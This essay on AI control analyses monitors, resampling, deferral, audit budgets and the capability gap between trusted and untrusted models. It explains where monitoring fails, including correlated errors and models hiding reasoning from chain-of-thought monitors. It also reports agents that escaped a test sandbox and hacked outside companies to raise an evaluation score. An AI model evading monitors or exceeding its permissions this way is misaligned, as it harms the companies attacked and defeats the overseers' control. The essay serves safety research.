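# Can more checking and better trusted models keep AI control working as AI systems grow stronger?

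## What defenders can scale, and what a ceiling on control means

AI control is the practice of using an AI system safely without having established that its aims are good. Most AI safety work is meant to shape a system's aims during training. Control covers what the people running the system can do to prevent serious harm if that training failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, makes control the second line of defence behind training. It treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might treat a clerk who holds keys and might be a thief.

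Some remedies come from computer security: limiting what an insider can reach, keeping logs and looking for odd behaviour. An AI system is easier to restrict than a human employee because its job is usually narrower. Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need only read access to the internet and write access to a short list of sites, a restriction that human programmers could not work under.

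Restrictions don't check the work, though, and a program with a hidden flaw can do damage within the permissions its author had. So control adds checkers. An *untrusted model*, a capable AI system whose aims nobody has verified, does the work. A *trusted model*, an AI system that the defenders judge safe to rely on, reviews the output, and a few people look at the cases it cannot settle. People cannot read everything, because expert attention is expensive and a deployed system produces far too much. Yet a convincing argument that control makes a system safe has to cover every output, as Shah and colleagues point out.

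A defender can trust a checker either because it is too weak to deceive anyone or because there is good evidence that its aims are sound. Developers can test for weakness by measuring how much the checker knows about its own situation and how well it reasons about strategy. Evidence of sound aims is scarce. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no reliable method existed for assessing how misaligned a model is. This scarcity pushes defenders towards weak checkers, which have trouble reviewing a strong model's work.

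### The defender's levers

Suppose an untrusted model repairs a bank's payment software one change at a time. Its operators have seven things they can do more of or do better.

*Resampling* means asking a model for the same step again. The defender can discard a suspicious change and use a fresh one, or draw several and run whichever looks least suspicious. Each extra sample requires another run of the model.

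*Incrimination* compares several samples for evidence that one of them is suspect. If one change touches the password file and nine others don't, the odd one deserves a closer look. Shah and colleagues add that if every sample looks suspicious, the defender has more reason to audit the whole interaction.

A *monitor* is a model that reads another model's work and scores how suspicious it is, and *monitoring compute* is the computing power it uses to do this. With more compute, a monitor can reason longer about each change or read the same change several times. Some changes can also get more compute than others. Shah and colleagues describe a cascade in which a filter that needs little compute checks everything and sends only the doubtful cases to slower, more accurate monitors.

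*Deferral* means having a trusted model or a person do a step instead of the untrusted model. The defender loses the stronger model's skill on that step but has no untrusted output to check. Doing nothing is the simplest fallback, but it is not always safe. If an AI is driving a car toward a wall, someone else has to steer once the AI is stopped.

In *editing*, a trusted model rewrites an output before anyone uses it. The survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts editing, which can remove malicious content before the code runs, with flagging, which leaves the output unchanged.

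The *audit budget* is the amount of expert human review available in a given period. Reviewers usually start with the outputs that have the highest suspicion scores. They can also assess whether the model that produced an output is dangerous, which may lead the operators to shut it down.

*Better trusted models* replace the checker instead of giving the old one more to do. The trusted model monitors, edits, and takes over many of the deferred steps, so upgrading it improves several of the other levers at once. But the new model must also be trusted, and if defenders trusted the old one because it was weak, they need a new justification for trusting a stronger one.

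### Two kinds of checking error

Every one of these checks can go wrong in two directions, and airport luggage screening shows both. An officer who waves through a bag with a knife in it has made a *false acceptance*: the checker passed something harmful. An officer who stops a bag because of a hair dryer has raised a *false alarm*: the checker flagged something harmless. (The more common term "false positive" is a nuisance in this field. In medicine and in monitoring it means an alarm over nothing, while many papers on verifiers, which are programs that check whether an answer is correct, use it for a wrong answer that gets through.)

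Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Suppose an airport scans 10,000 bags a day, ten of which contain a knife. On a strict setting, the scanner misses one knife but also flags 5% of the harmless bags, or about 500. On a lenient setting, it flags only 1% of them, about 100, but misses four knives. If the staff can open only 200 bags a day, the airport can't use the strict setting. To miss fewer knives, it can hire more staff to open more bags, or buy a scanner that tells knives from hair dryers more reliably and so misses fewer knives for the same number of opened bags.

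AI monitoring has the same structure. Shah and colleagues say recall, the share of harmful actions that the system catches, is critical because monitoring may be the last line of defence. They also want precision, the share of alarms that flag real harmful actions, to be high enough to keep the overhead manageable. A monitor's false acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many false alarms defenders accept to achieve it and whether the audit budget could cover them.

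### The ceiling and the tolerated gap

Checks that work on one model may fail on a more capable one, because its harmful outputs may be harder to tell from its harmless ones. The *capability ceiling* is the highest capability the untrusted model can have while the checks still meet a fixed safety standard. For example, an operator might require that no more than one harmful change in a thousand gets through, and that the checks raise no more alarms than the auditors can handle.

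The ceiling has to be measured at a fixed level of risk, because an operator could otherwise raise it by accepting more risk, without improving control. An operator could also avoid the ceiling by deferring every step to the trusted model, but would then get no benefit from having a stronger one.

The *capability gap* is the difference in capability, on some common scale, between the worker and the trusted model that checks it. Checking gets harder mostly because of this gap. Shah and colleagues assume that supervision gets harder as the gap widens, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which weak language models could judge strong ones in some settings but failed once the gap grew too large. The *tolerated gap* is the largest capability gap at which the checks still meet the safety standard. The ceiling is then the trusted model's capability plus the tolerated gap.

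In principle, defenders can measure the tolerated gap. A test team plays a hostile untrusted model and records how often harm gets past the checks. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker models gives a curve, and the tolerated gap is the point where the curve crosses the standard. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models such a curve mathematically, giving the probability of successful oversight as a function of the capabilities of overseer and overseen. The result depends heavily on the task. At a gap of 400 points on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% in a war game. So a developer has to measure the tolerated gap separately for each task and set of checks.

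Raising the ceiling lets defenders safely use a more capable model than before, which is different from delaying the date when the untrusted model reaches the ceiling. A developer who stops training new models for six months delays that date by six months without raising the ceiling. Doubling spending on monitoring may raise the ceiling once, and the untrusted model then needs some time to reach the new level. Whether the date is only delayed or never comes depends on how fast the trusted and untrusted models improve.

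### How much time is left

Simple arithmetic makes the difference visible. If both models improve at a steady rate, the gap after some number of years equals the present gap plus that number times the difference between the two growth rates. Setting this equal to the tolerated gap and solving for the years gives:

time left = (tolerated gap − present gap) / (growth of the untrusted model − growth of the trusted model)

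In an example with invented numbers, the untrusted model scores 158 points and the trusted model 150, a gap of 8. The largest tolerated gap is 14, so the ceiling for the untrusted model is 164, which is 6 points above its current score. The untrusted model gains 15 points a year. The trusted model gains 12, and the ceiling rises with it. The 6-point margin therefore shrinks by 3 points a year and runs out after 2 years, when the untrusted model and the ceiling are both at 188.

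| Invented case | Tolerated gap | Growth of untrusted model | Growth of trusted model | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Three more points of tolerated gap | 17 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Frozen trusted model | 14 | 15 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Frozen trusted model, three more points | 17 | 15 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Trusted model grows slightly faster | 14 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| Equal growth | 14 | 15 | 15 | no crossing date |

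In the starting case, raising the tolerated gap by three points, through better monitoring or a larger audit budget, keeps control working for another year. If the defenders never upgrade their trusted model, the same increase adds only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The added time equals the increase in the tolerated gap divided by the difference in growth rates, so better checks add the most time when the trusted model is nearly keeping up.

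In the formula, a better trusted model can reduce the present gap or slow its growth. A single upgrade of three points cuts the present gap from 8 to 5 and adds one year, the same as raising the tolerated gap by three points. A lasting rise in the trusted model's growth from 12 points a year to 14 triples the time left. If the trusted model grows as fast as the untrusted one, the gap stays at 8 points and never reaches the tolerated limit, even if the checks don't improve.

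A real scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), gives a sense of how large these numbers are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the index by combining many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scores 161. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released eight months earlier, is 8 points below Sol, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is 14 points below Sol. This comparison shows only the size of the steps, not which model could safely check which. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the invented 15.

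Using a real scale also shows how rough any real calculation would be. The 90% confidence range is 158.7 to 164.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 151.3 to 155.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. If we compare opposite ends of the two ranges, which overstates the uncertainty, the gap between the two models could be anything from under 4 points to over 13. In the invented example, that translates to between about three months and three and a half years.

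A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 6-point gap between the two fields is as large as the margin in the example. A high score also may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

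Growth rates are no steadier. Epoch AI finds that progress in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. In the example, a much smaller change, from 15 to 18 points a year in the untrusted model's growth, halves the time left. Shah and colleagues assume that capability rises without large jumps as developers put in more computing power and research, but they assume no limit on how fast it may rise per calendar year, because AI systems might come to speed up AI research. On that view, the margin in points is a better basis for planning than the date.

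The weakest assumption in the formula is that the tolerated gap stays constant while both models improve. A checker at 200 points may not check a worker at 214 as well as a checker at 150 checks one at 164, and the success rates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* fall further when the overseen systems are stronger. If the tolerated gap in the example shrank by one point a year, the margin would close at 4 points a year instead of 3, leaving 1.5 years instead of 2. The effect is larger if both models improve at the same rate. The gap between them would not widen, but the checks would still fall below the standard after six years because the tolerated gap would shrink.

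## Three views on whether defenders can keep up

Defenders have at best rough figures for the four terms in the formula for the time left, so people disagree about what extra checking achieves. People who hold the *keep-pace view* expect trusted models to improve about as fast as untrusted ones and the tolerated gap to hold steady, so that control works for as long as defenders keep paying for it. On the *falling-behind view*, the gap between the models widens or the tolerated gap shrinks, so each improvement in checking adds less time than the one before. People who hold the *buying-time view* accept that the checks may fail one day and care mainly about what researchers get done before then.

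The three views have overlapping supporters. OpenAI stated the keep-pace view in August 2026, and nineteen days later its chief scientist published an essay that contains much of the case against it. Both texts followed the same event. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

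### Keeping pace

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents an ambitious version of the view that defenders can keep pace. The post is about the safeguards the company tightened after the July break-ins. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It says this will let monitoring, alignment and security measures all "scale with model capability".

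That goes further than a promise to spend more. If every advance in the worker brings an equal advance in the checker, the gap stays at 8 points, as in the equal-growth case of the invented example.

Those who think a checker that is always 8 points behind would be good enough usually argue that checking is easier than doing. OpenAI's post does not make this argument, but the keep-pace view depends on something like it whenever the checker is the weaker model. For example, someone who looks for the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order succeeds only at the twenty-fourth, 89, while checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

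Some of the work on the bank's payment software is like this. The untrusted model may need hours to find a repair, and a test shows in seconds whether payments go through again. But the test shows much less about whether the change does anything else. To establish that it doesn't, a checker has to rule out bad behaviour on every possible input. Control depends mostly on this harder kind of checking, so the factoring example makes the defender's job look easier than it is.

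Falling costs are a weaker reason for optimism. If running a model of a given ability gets cheaper each year, the bank can have every change read twice for the price of one reading. That helps if the worker stays the same, but if the worker improves, a second reading by the same model may not be enough, and the bank may need a better reader.

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks models in layers. The first layer is activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish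 that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Layers of this kind use less compute, but their miss rates don't multiply, because the investigators never see the harmful actions that the classifiers pass. For miss rates to multiply, each checker has to see everything. If three checkers read every change to the payment software, each misses 10% of the harmful ones, and their misses are independent, only one harmful change in a thousand gets past all three, which matches the example standard from earlier. False alarms also add up. If each checker stops 1% of the harmless changes, together they may stop almost 3%. Restrictions can add a layer that still applies when the monitors overlook an agent. OpenAI says it has designed its network controls so that one compromised workload does not, by itself, give access to the internet.

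Trust is a harder problem for the keep-pace view. Defenders can rely on a model as capable as the worker only if they have good evidence of that model's aims, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind knew of no reliable test for this in 2025. Their plan needs such a test less than OpenAI's argument does, because the plan does not rely on control alone.

The OpenAI post provides little evidence. It gives an expectation about future models and describes a system, but has no figures for how much harm the system catches. OpenAI also reports there that it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Stopping training so that the checks can catch up means keeping pace partly by slowing AI development. OpenAI acknowledges this fairly openly in its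 later account of the July incident, where it says it wants safeguards to stay ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed to meet that standard".

This view can still be tested. A developer could have a test team play a hostile untrusted model at each new generation, upgrade the checker on its normal schedule, and hold false alarms and the share of compute spent on checking constant. If defenders are keeping pace, the false acceptance rate will stay level across generations. A steady rise over several generations would be strong evidence that they are falling behind, even if each upgrade improved the checker.

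### Falling behind

The best evidence for the falling-behind view concerns a tool that has worked well until now. Modern models reason in writing before they act, and a monitor can read this *chain of thought*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this monitoring his company's primary bet for finding out whether alignment training has worked. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that if developers reward a model only for its results and never for how its reasoning looks, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text. A monitor can then see the part of the model's ability that comes from written reasoning.

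Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between what developers train and what they leave alone. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they are becoming much smarter without written reasoning.

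The last cause affects the tolerated gap most directly. If the untrusted model works out in writing whether to leave a flaw in the payment software, a fairly weak monitor can catch it by reading that reasoning. But if the model can work this out without writing anything down, the same monitor has to find the flaw in the code, which is much harder with the gap unchanged. So the tolerated gap can shrink even if the checks get no worse. Pachocki gives no figures for the decline, so it is hard to say how fast this is happening.

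Shared blind spots are another reason to expect trouble, though Pachocki does not raise them. The three checkers let through only one harmful change in a thousand if their mistakes are independent. If half of each checker's misses are the same cases, about 5% of harmful changes get past all three, which is fifty times the standard. A fourth checker with the same weakness would barely help. Monitors built by one company from similar models and data could easily have correlated errors, but this would need to be measured.

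Growth rates also matter. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* quotes a joint blog post by Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which says that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress "within the next few years". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI says its researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. This figure measures the amount of work, and research may not speed up in proportion.

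Faster progress hurts defenders even when it speeds up both sides equally. If automated research doubles both growth rates in the invented example, to 30 and 24 points a year, the trusted model still improves four-fifths as fast as the untrusted one. But the gap between them widens by 6 points a year instead of 3, so the margin runs out after one year instead of two. That halves the time people have to write the safety tests, hire the auditors and argue about the results.

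Acceleration may also favour the untrusted model. Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Developers can measure whether a model solves a coding problem but have no comparable score for whether it deserves trust, so automated research may well produce capable models faster than trusted checkers. Pachocki makes a weaker claim, warning that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence".

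He holds the falling-behind view with reservations. He calls the problems with chain-of-thought monitoring "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. He also wants to use powerful, aligned AI for defence. He points out that earlier advances in alignment and monitoring, including chain-of-thought monitoring, came out of general progress in AI, which supports the keep-pace view. He recommends strengthening the safeguards and coordinating on slowing down.

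He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. If developers respect that limit, the first sign of failing control would be capable models that sit unused because nobody can check them, and a disaster would come only if someone lost patience and used one anyway. To test the more pessimistic version of the view, a developer could double its spending on checks several times and record how many points each doubling adds to the tolerated gap. If the additions shrink towards zero while the models keep improving, extra effort is only postponing failure.

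### Buying time

Postponement may be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a policy of slowing the improvement of AI models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He says companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so, but he does not propose a halt to training.

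Amodei thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause, because researchers could not have used the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that worries researchers. He argues that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time, which are better-run operations, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

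A year or two is a long time by his estimates. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

A slowdown would lower the growth rates in the formula, probably for both trusted and untrusted models, since they come from largely the same research. If it halves both rates in the invented example, to 7.5 and 6 points a year, the margin lasts four years instead of two, and the untrusted model still reaches the ceiling at 188 points. On the buying-time view, a slowdown and better checks are both worth having because they give researchers more time to find out whether a model's aims are good. Once researchers can establish that for the strongest models, those models need far less control.

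Many people at the AI companies want at least the option of slowing down. On 28 July 2026 a group of them published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including Pachocki's. The signatories ask the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self-improvement*). They do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and they turn to governments because, in their view, no company or country can slow AI development alone. Altman gave a broader reason for pacing in a podcast interview quoted by Axios. He wants "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", which would help even if the companies learned nothing new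 about alignment.

One condition for any of this to work is that defenders actually get the time, and the record on that is mixed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, while US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. The Indian Express reports that Amodei does not want American companies to slow down on their own if Chinese ones are free to continue. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

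Researchers also have to use the extra time to gather evidence. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. This is a good objection, because a developer that cannot tell an aligned model from a misaligned one today needs some reason to expect that it could in two years. Without such a reason, the extra time only postpones the problem. A year of extra time should be judged by whether developers can say, at the end of it, which models they now have grounds to trust and did not trust before.

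### The five questions on which the views part

People who hold the three views wrote mostly about safeguards in general, so what each view implies about particular measures is partly inference. The views differ on five questions.

1. *Do repeated checks add information?* The bank can draw ten versions of a change or ask five judges about one version. On the keep-pace view, the later samples and judges still catch harmful changes that the earlier ones missed. On the falling-behind view they mostly repeat the same verdict, and more so as the untrusted model gets stronger, because the remaining misses are the ones all the checkers share. Someone who wants to buy time can accept that the gains run out, as long as they run out late enough to cover the years that alignment research needs.

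2. *What does monitoring compute buy?* OpenAI estimates its monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the compute it monitors. If defenders are keeping pace, a share of about that size should go on being enough for each new generation. If they are falling behind, the share has to climb just to hold the false acceptance rate level, or the rate stops responding to money at all. On the buying-time view the useful figure is the number of months that each extra percentage point adds. Those months depend on the growth rates as much as on the monitor.

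3. *Do trusted models keep up?* This question matters most, because the difference between the growth rates decides whether there is a crossing date. The keep-pace view implies a kind of succession, in which today's untrusted model becomes a trusted checker after enough testing, soon enough to check the next one. The falling-behind view implies that the queue gets longer. Stronger models keep arriving, but the evidence about their aims does not, and the best model that anyone has grounds to trust gets older and older relative to the frontier. Amodei's speed limits fit a middle answer, that trusted models can keep up if developers hold the untrusted ones back.

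4. *What does intervention cost in usefulness?* Deferral and editing replace the stronger model's work with the trusted model's. That costs little if few steps are risky and the trusted model handles those steps nearly as well, which is what the keep-pace view requires. The worry on the other side is that the risky steps are often the difficult ones, where the stronger model is most worth having, and that their number grows with the work people give it. Operators would then have to choose between the benefit and the safety standard. For anyone who is buying time, even a steep cost may be acceptable because it is temporary. OpenAI says its tighter security has already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the cost of restrictions is substantial even before deferral and editing come into it.

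5. *Can human audit grow?* Expert hours will not grow as fast as AI output. Suppose monitors flag 20,000 doubtful cases a day and automated investigators settle 99% of them, which leaves 200 for people. If the volume grows tenfold, the investigators have to settle 99.9% to leave the same 200. The keep-pace view implies that they can do this without settling more cases wrongly. On the falling-behind view they can't, and the cases that do reach people also get harder, so that an expert needs longer for each one. OpenAI says it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which human reviewers do not. The buying-time answer is partly to slow the agents' development and partly to bring in more people. Amodei has committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, although they do not get all of that access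 in practice, according to thezvi. They verify whether the company follows its safety practices and help assess its models and training, and someone still has to read the 200 cases.

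## Whether more samples and more judges add information

Most of the evidence on repeated checking comes from research on getting better answers from language models. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries becomes much more useful if something can pick out the correct try. Researchers have therefore measured what happens when a model answers many times and a *verifier* chooses which answer to submit. The verifier may be a set of tests, a vote, or another model acting as judge. A bank that rejects a suspicious change to its payment software and asks for another one follows the same procedure. The wrong answers in this research are nearly all unintentional mistakes, such as a program that crashes on an empty list, so they are only a stand-in for harmful outputs.

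### The limit on resampling

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the limit from three probabilities. Each sample is right with probability p. The checker passes a right sample with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false acceptance rate. The defender draws N samples and uses one picked at random from those that pass. If none pass, the defender uses nothing.

A single sample is both right and accepted with probability a = tp. It is accepted at all, right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). All N samples fail the check with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever accepted sample the defender picks, the chance that it is right is a/s, the share of accepted samples that are right. Multiplying the two gives:

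success after N samples = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first doesn't move, so success levels off at a/s.

Suppose a sample is right with probability p = 0.3, and the judge accepts a right output with probability t = 0.95 and a wrong one with probability f = 0.1. A sample is then accepted with probability s = 0.355, and both right and accepted with probability a = 0.285. If we use the first output the judge accepts, we get a right output 29% of the time with one sample and 66% of the time with four, but never more than about 80% of the time, however many samples we draw. Halving f to 0.05 raises that limit to 89%.

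| Samples | False acceptance rate | Right output used | Wrong output used | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 66.4% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| No limit | 10% | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 5% | 70.0% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 87.2% | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| No limit | 5% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0% |

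The third column matters most to people who want answers, but the fourth matters more for control, and it rises too. With one sample and the weaker checker, a wrong output gets used in 7% of cases. This rises to almost 20% if the defender keeps asking until something passes, because each rejection gives the model another try with the same 7% chance of getting something wrong past the same checker.

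How much risk resampling adds depends on how often the samples are harmful. Suppose one change in a hundred to the payment software is harmful, at random, and the checker passes 99% of the harmless changes and 10% of the harmful ones. Then about 0.1% of the changes that the bank uses are harmful, whether it allows one try or a thousand, so resampling adds almost no risk. But suppose every sample is harmful on one particular step. The checker catches 90% of them, so a single try gets through 10% of the time, and at least one of ten tries gets through 65% of the time. A model with a low average rate of harm can still produce only harmful samples on a few steps.

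### Why later tries are worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had pointed out the ceiling two years earlier in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and measured it on short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each benchmark has a few tests per problem, and other researchers had written extended versions with many more. The three used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the standard for correctness, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance. They collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem.

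Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some weak models, even the passing programs were right less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling, even if computing power is free, because resampling can only choose among programs that pass.

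The researchers also calculated the best number of tries when wrong programs do damage. A right program scored 1 point, and a wrong one that passed the check lost points. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was zero, which means not using the model at all. The damage from extra tries grew quickly for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

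Later tries are right less often because the problems differ in difficulty. The language model solves the easy ones within a try or two, so the problems that reach a third try are mostly hard ones, where most of what it writes is wrong. Stroebl and co-authors describe this with a simple mathematical model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. About 58% of the problems are easy, and Llama gets them right 87% of the time. It gets the other 42%, the hard ones, right 13% of the time. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

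With these values, a program that passes on the first try is wrong 16% of the time. One rejection raises the chance that the problem is hard from 42% to 83%, and a program that passes on the second try is wrong 42% of the time. For a program that passes on the third try, this rises to 58%.

The same thing happens in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-mark solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts found that 28% of the solutions that first passed on the second try were wrong, rising to 35% for those that took three or four tries and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models that re-marked the solutions found only 13% and 24% wrong in the last group, so a defender who relied on either model would have missed most of the wrong solutions there.

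Rejections are therefore evidence that a step is harmful, and a defender who keeps only the sample that passed wastes that evidence. Suppose that on 1% of steps the untrusted model always produces something harmful, and the checker catches 90% of those samples. On the other 99% of steps the model never does, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of samples. After one rejection, the chance that the step is harmful is 48%. After two, it is 99%. This is a strong case for stopping at two rejections and sending the step to a person.

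The 99% depends on false alarms occurring at random, though. A harmless change to the bank's login code has to touch passwords, so a monitor that flags the first version will probably flag the second for the same reason. If false alarms always repeat this way, the chance after two rejections is 45%, slightly lower than after one, so the second sample gives the defender almost no new information.

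### Stronger models against the same tests

A fixed set of tests lets through a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar measured what share of 17 models' wrong HumanEval programs passed the original tests. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the models by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by ability. He found the same pattern with ten models on MBPP and with three on programming-contest problems. A weak model's wrong program probably fails at once, while a strong model's is more likely to fail only in some rare case that the tests don't cover.

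Iyengar calls this a replication of the earlier paper, though that paper's headline result seems to point the other way. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models, while Iyengar's figure is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which is higher for strong ones. Both can be true. For example, a weak model might get 20 programs in 100 right, with tests that pass all of those and 5% of the 80 wrong ones. Then 4 of the 24 passing programs are wrong, or 17%. If a strong model gets 90 right, and the tests pass all of those and 30% of its 10 wrong ones, then 3 of the 93 passing programs are wrong, or 3%. The strong model's wrong programs pass six times as often, but it writes so few of them that a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong.

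The second measure is the one that matters for control. The strong model comes out ahead in the example because honest mistakes become rarer as a model improves, but nothing similar makes deliberate harm rarer. If both models deliberately put a harmful change into 10 out of 100 programs, and the tests caught those changes at the same rate as each model's mistakes, an average of 0.5 of the weak model's 10 harmful programs would pass, compared with 3 of the strong model's.

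Some of the decline in checking comes only from using an outdated pass mark. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller 8B model to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With the same pass mark for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. He then set a separate pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had been scoring the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong.

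Passing 90% of right answers means holding false alarms at 10%, so this is close to the comparison needed to test for a capability ceiling. On that comparison the checkers had not fallen behind. This supports the keep-pace view, but only weakly, because the two models come from the same family and a count of reward models doesn't measure how large any remaining difference is. A 10% false alarm rate would also flag far more outputs than human reviewers could look at. Resetting the pass mark is an easy fix, though, because it takes only a batch of outputs from the new model that are known to be harmless. The defender still needs harmful outputs to measure how much gets through afterwards. This fix isn't available for a test that returns only pass or fail, because it has no pass mark to adjust.

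Scores also let the defender draw several versions of a change and use the one with the best score, instead of picking at random among those that pass. Iyengar shows that, as more versions are drawn, the success rate approaches the share of right answers among the very highest scores. This share can be higher or lower than a/s, and his data include both cases. One combined score, built from many weak verifiers, picked a right answer 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same score managed only about 43%, less than a single call to one judge. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the chosen answer is one the scorer rates very highly, and on GPQA those answers were often wrong.

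### When another judge helps

Instead of drawing more changes, the bank can ask more judges about each one and go by the majority. Iyengar gives the exact condition under which this backfires. Call F_1 the share of wrong answers that one judge accepts and F_k the share that a majority of k judges accepts, and let T_1 and T_k be the same shares for right answers. Going from one judge to k lowers the limit on success when:

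F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In words, the vote must raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This is because the limit a/s for k judges is pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k), which for a given p depends only on the ratio of F_k to T_k.

A majority vote makes a judge's more likely verdict even more likely. If a wrong answer fools a judge 25% of the time, independently on each call, a majority of nine judges accepts it only 5% of the time, but if it fools a judge 75% of the time, the majority accepts it 95% of the time. The effect of a larger panel therefore depends on how many wrong answers fool a single judge more than half the time and how many do so less than half the time.

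Iyengar measured this with eight language-model judges and answers from Llama 3.1 70B, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Moving from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The limit fell on 61% of the problems, while the average stayed at about 72%. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra calls did not help.

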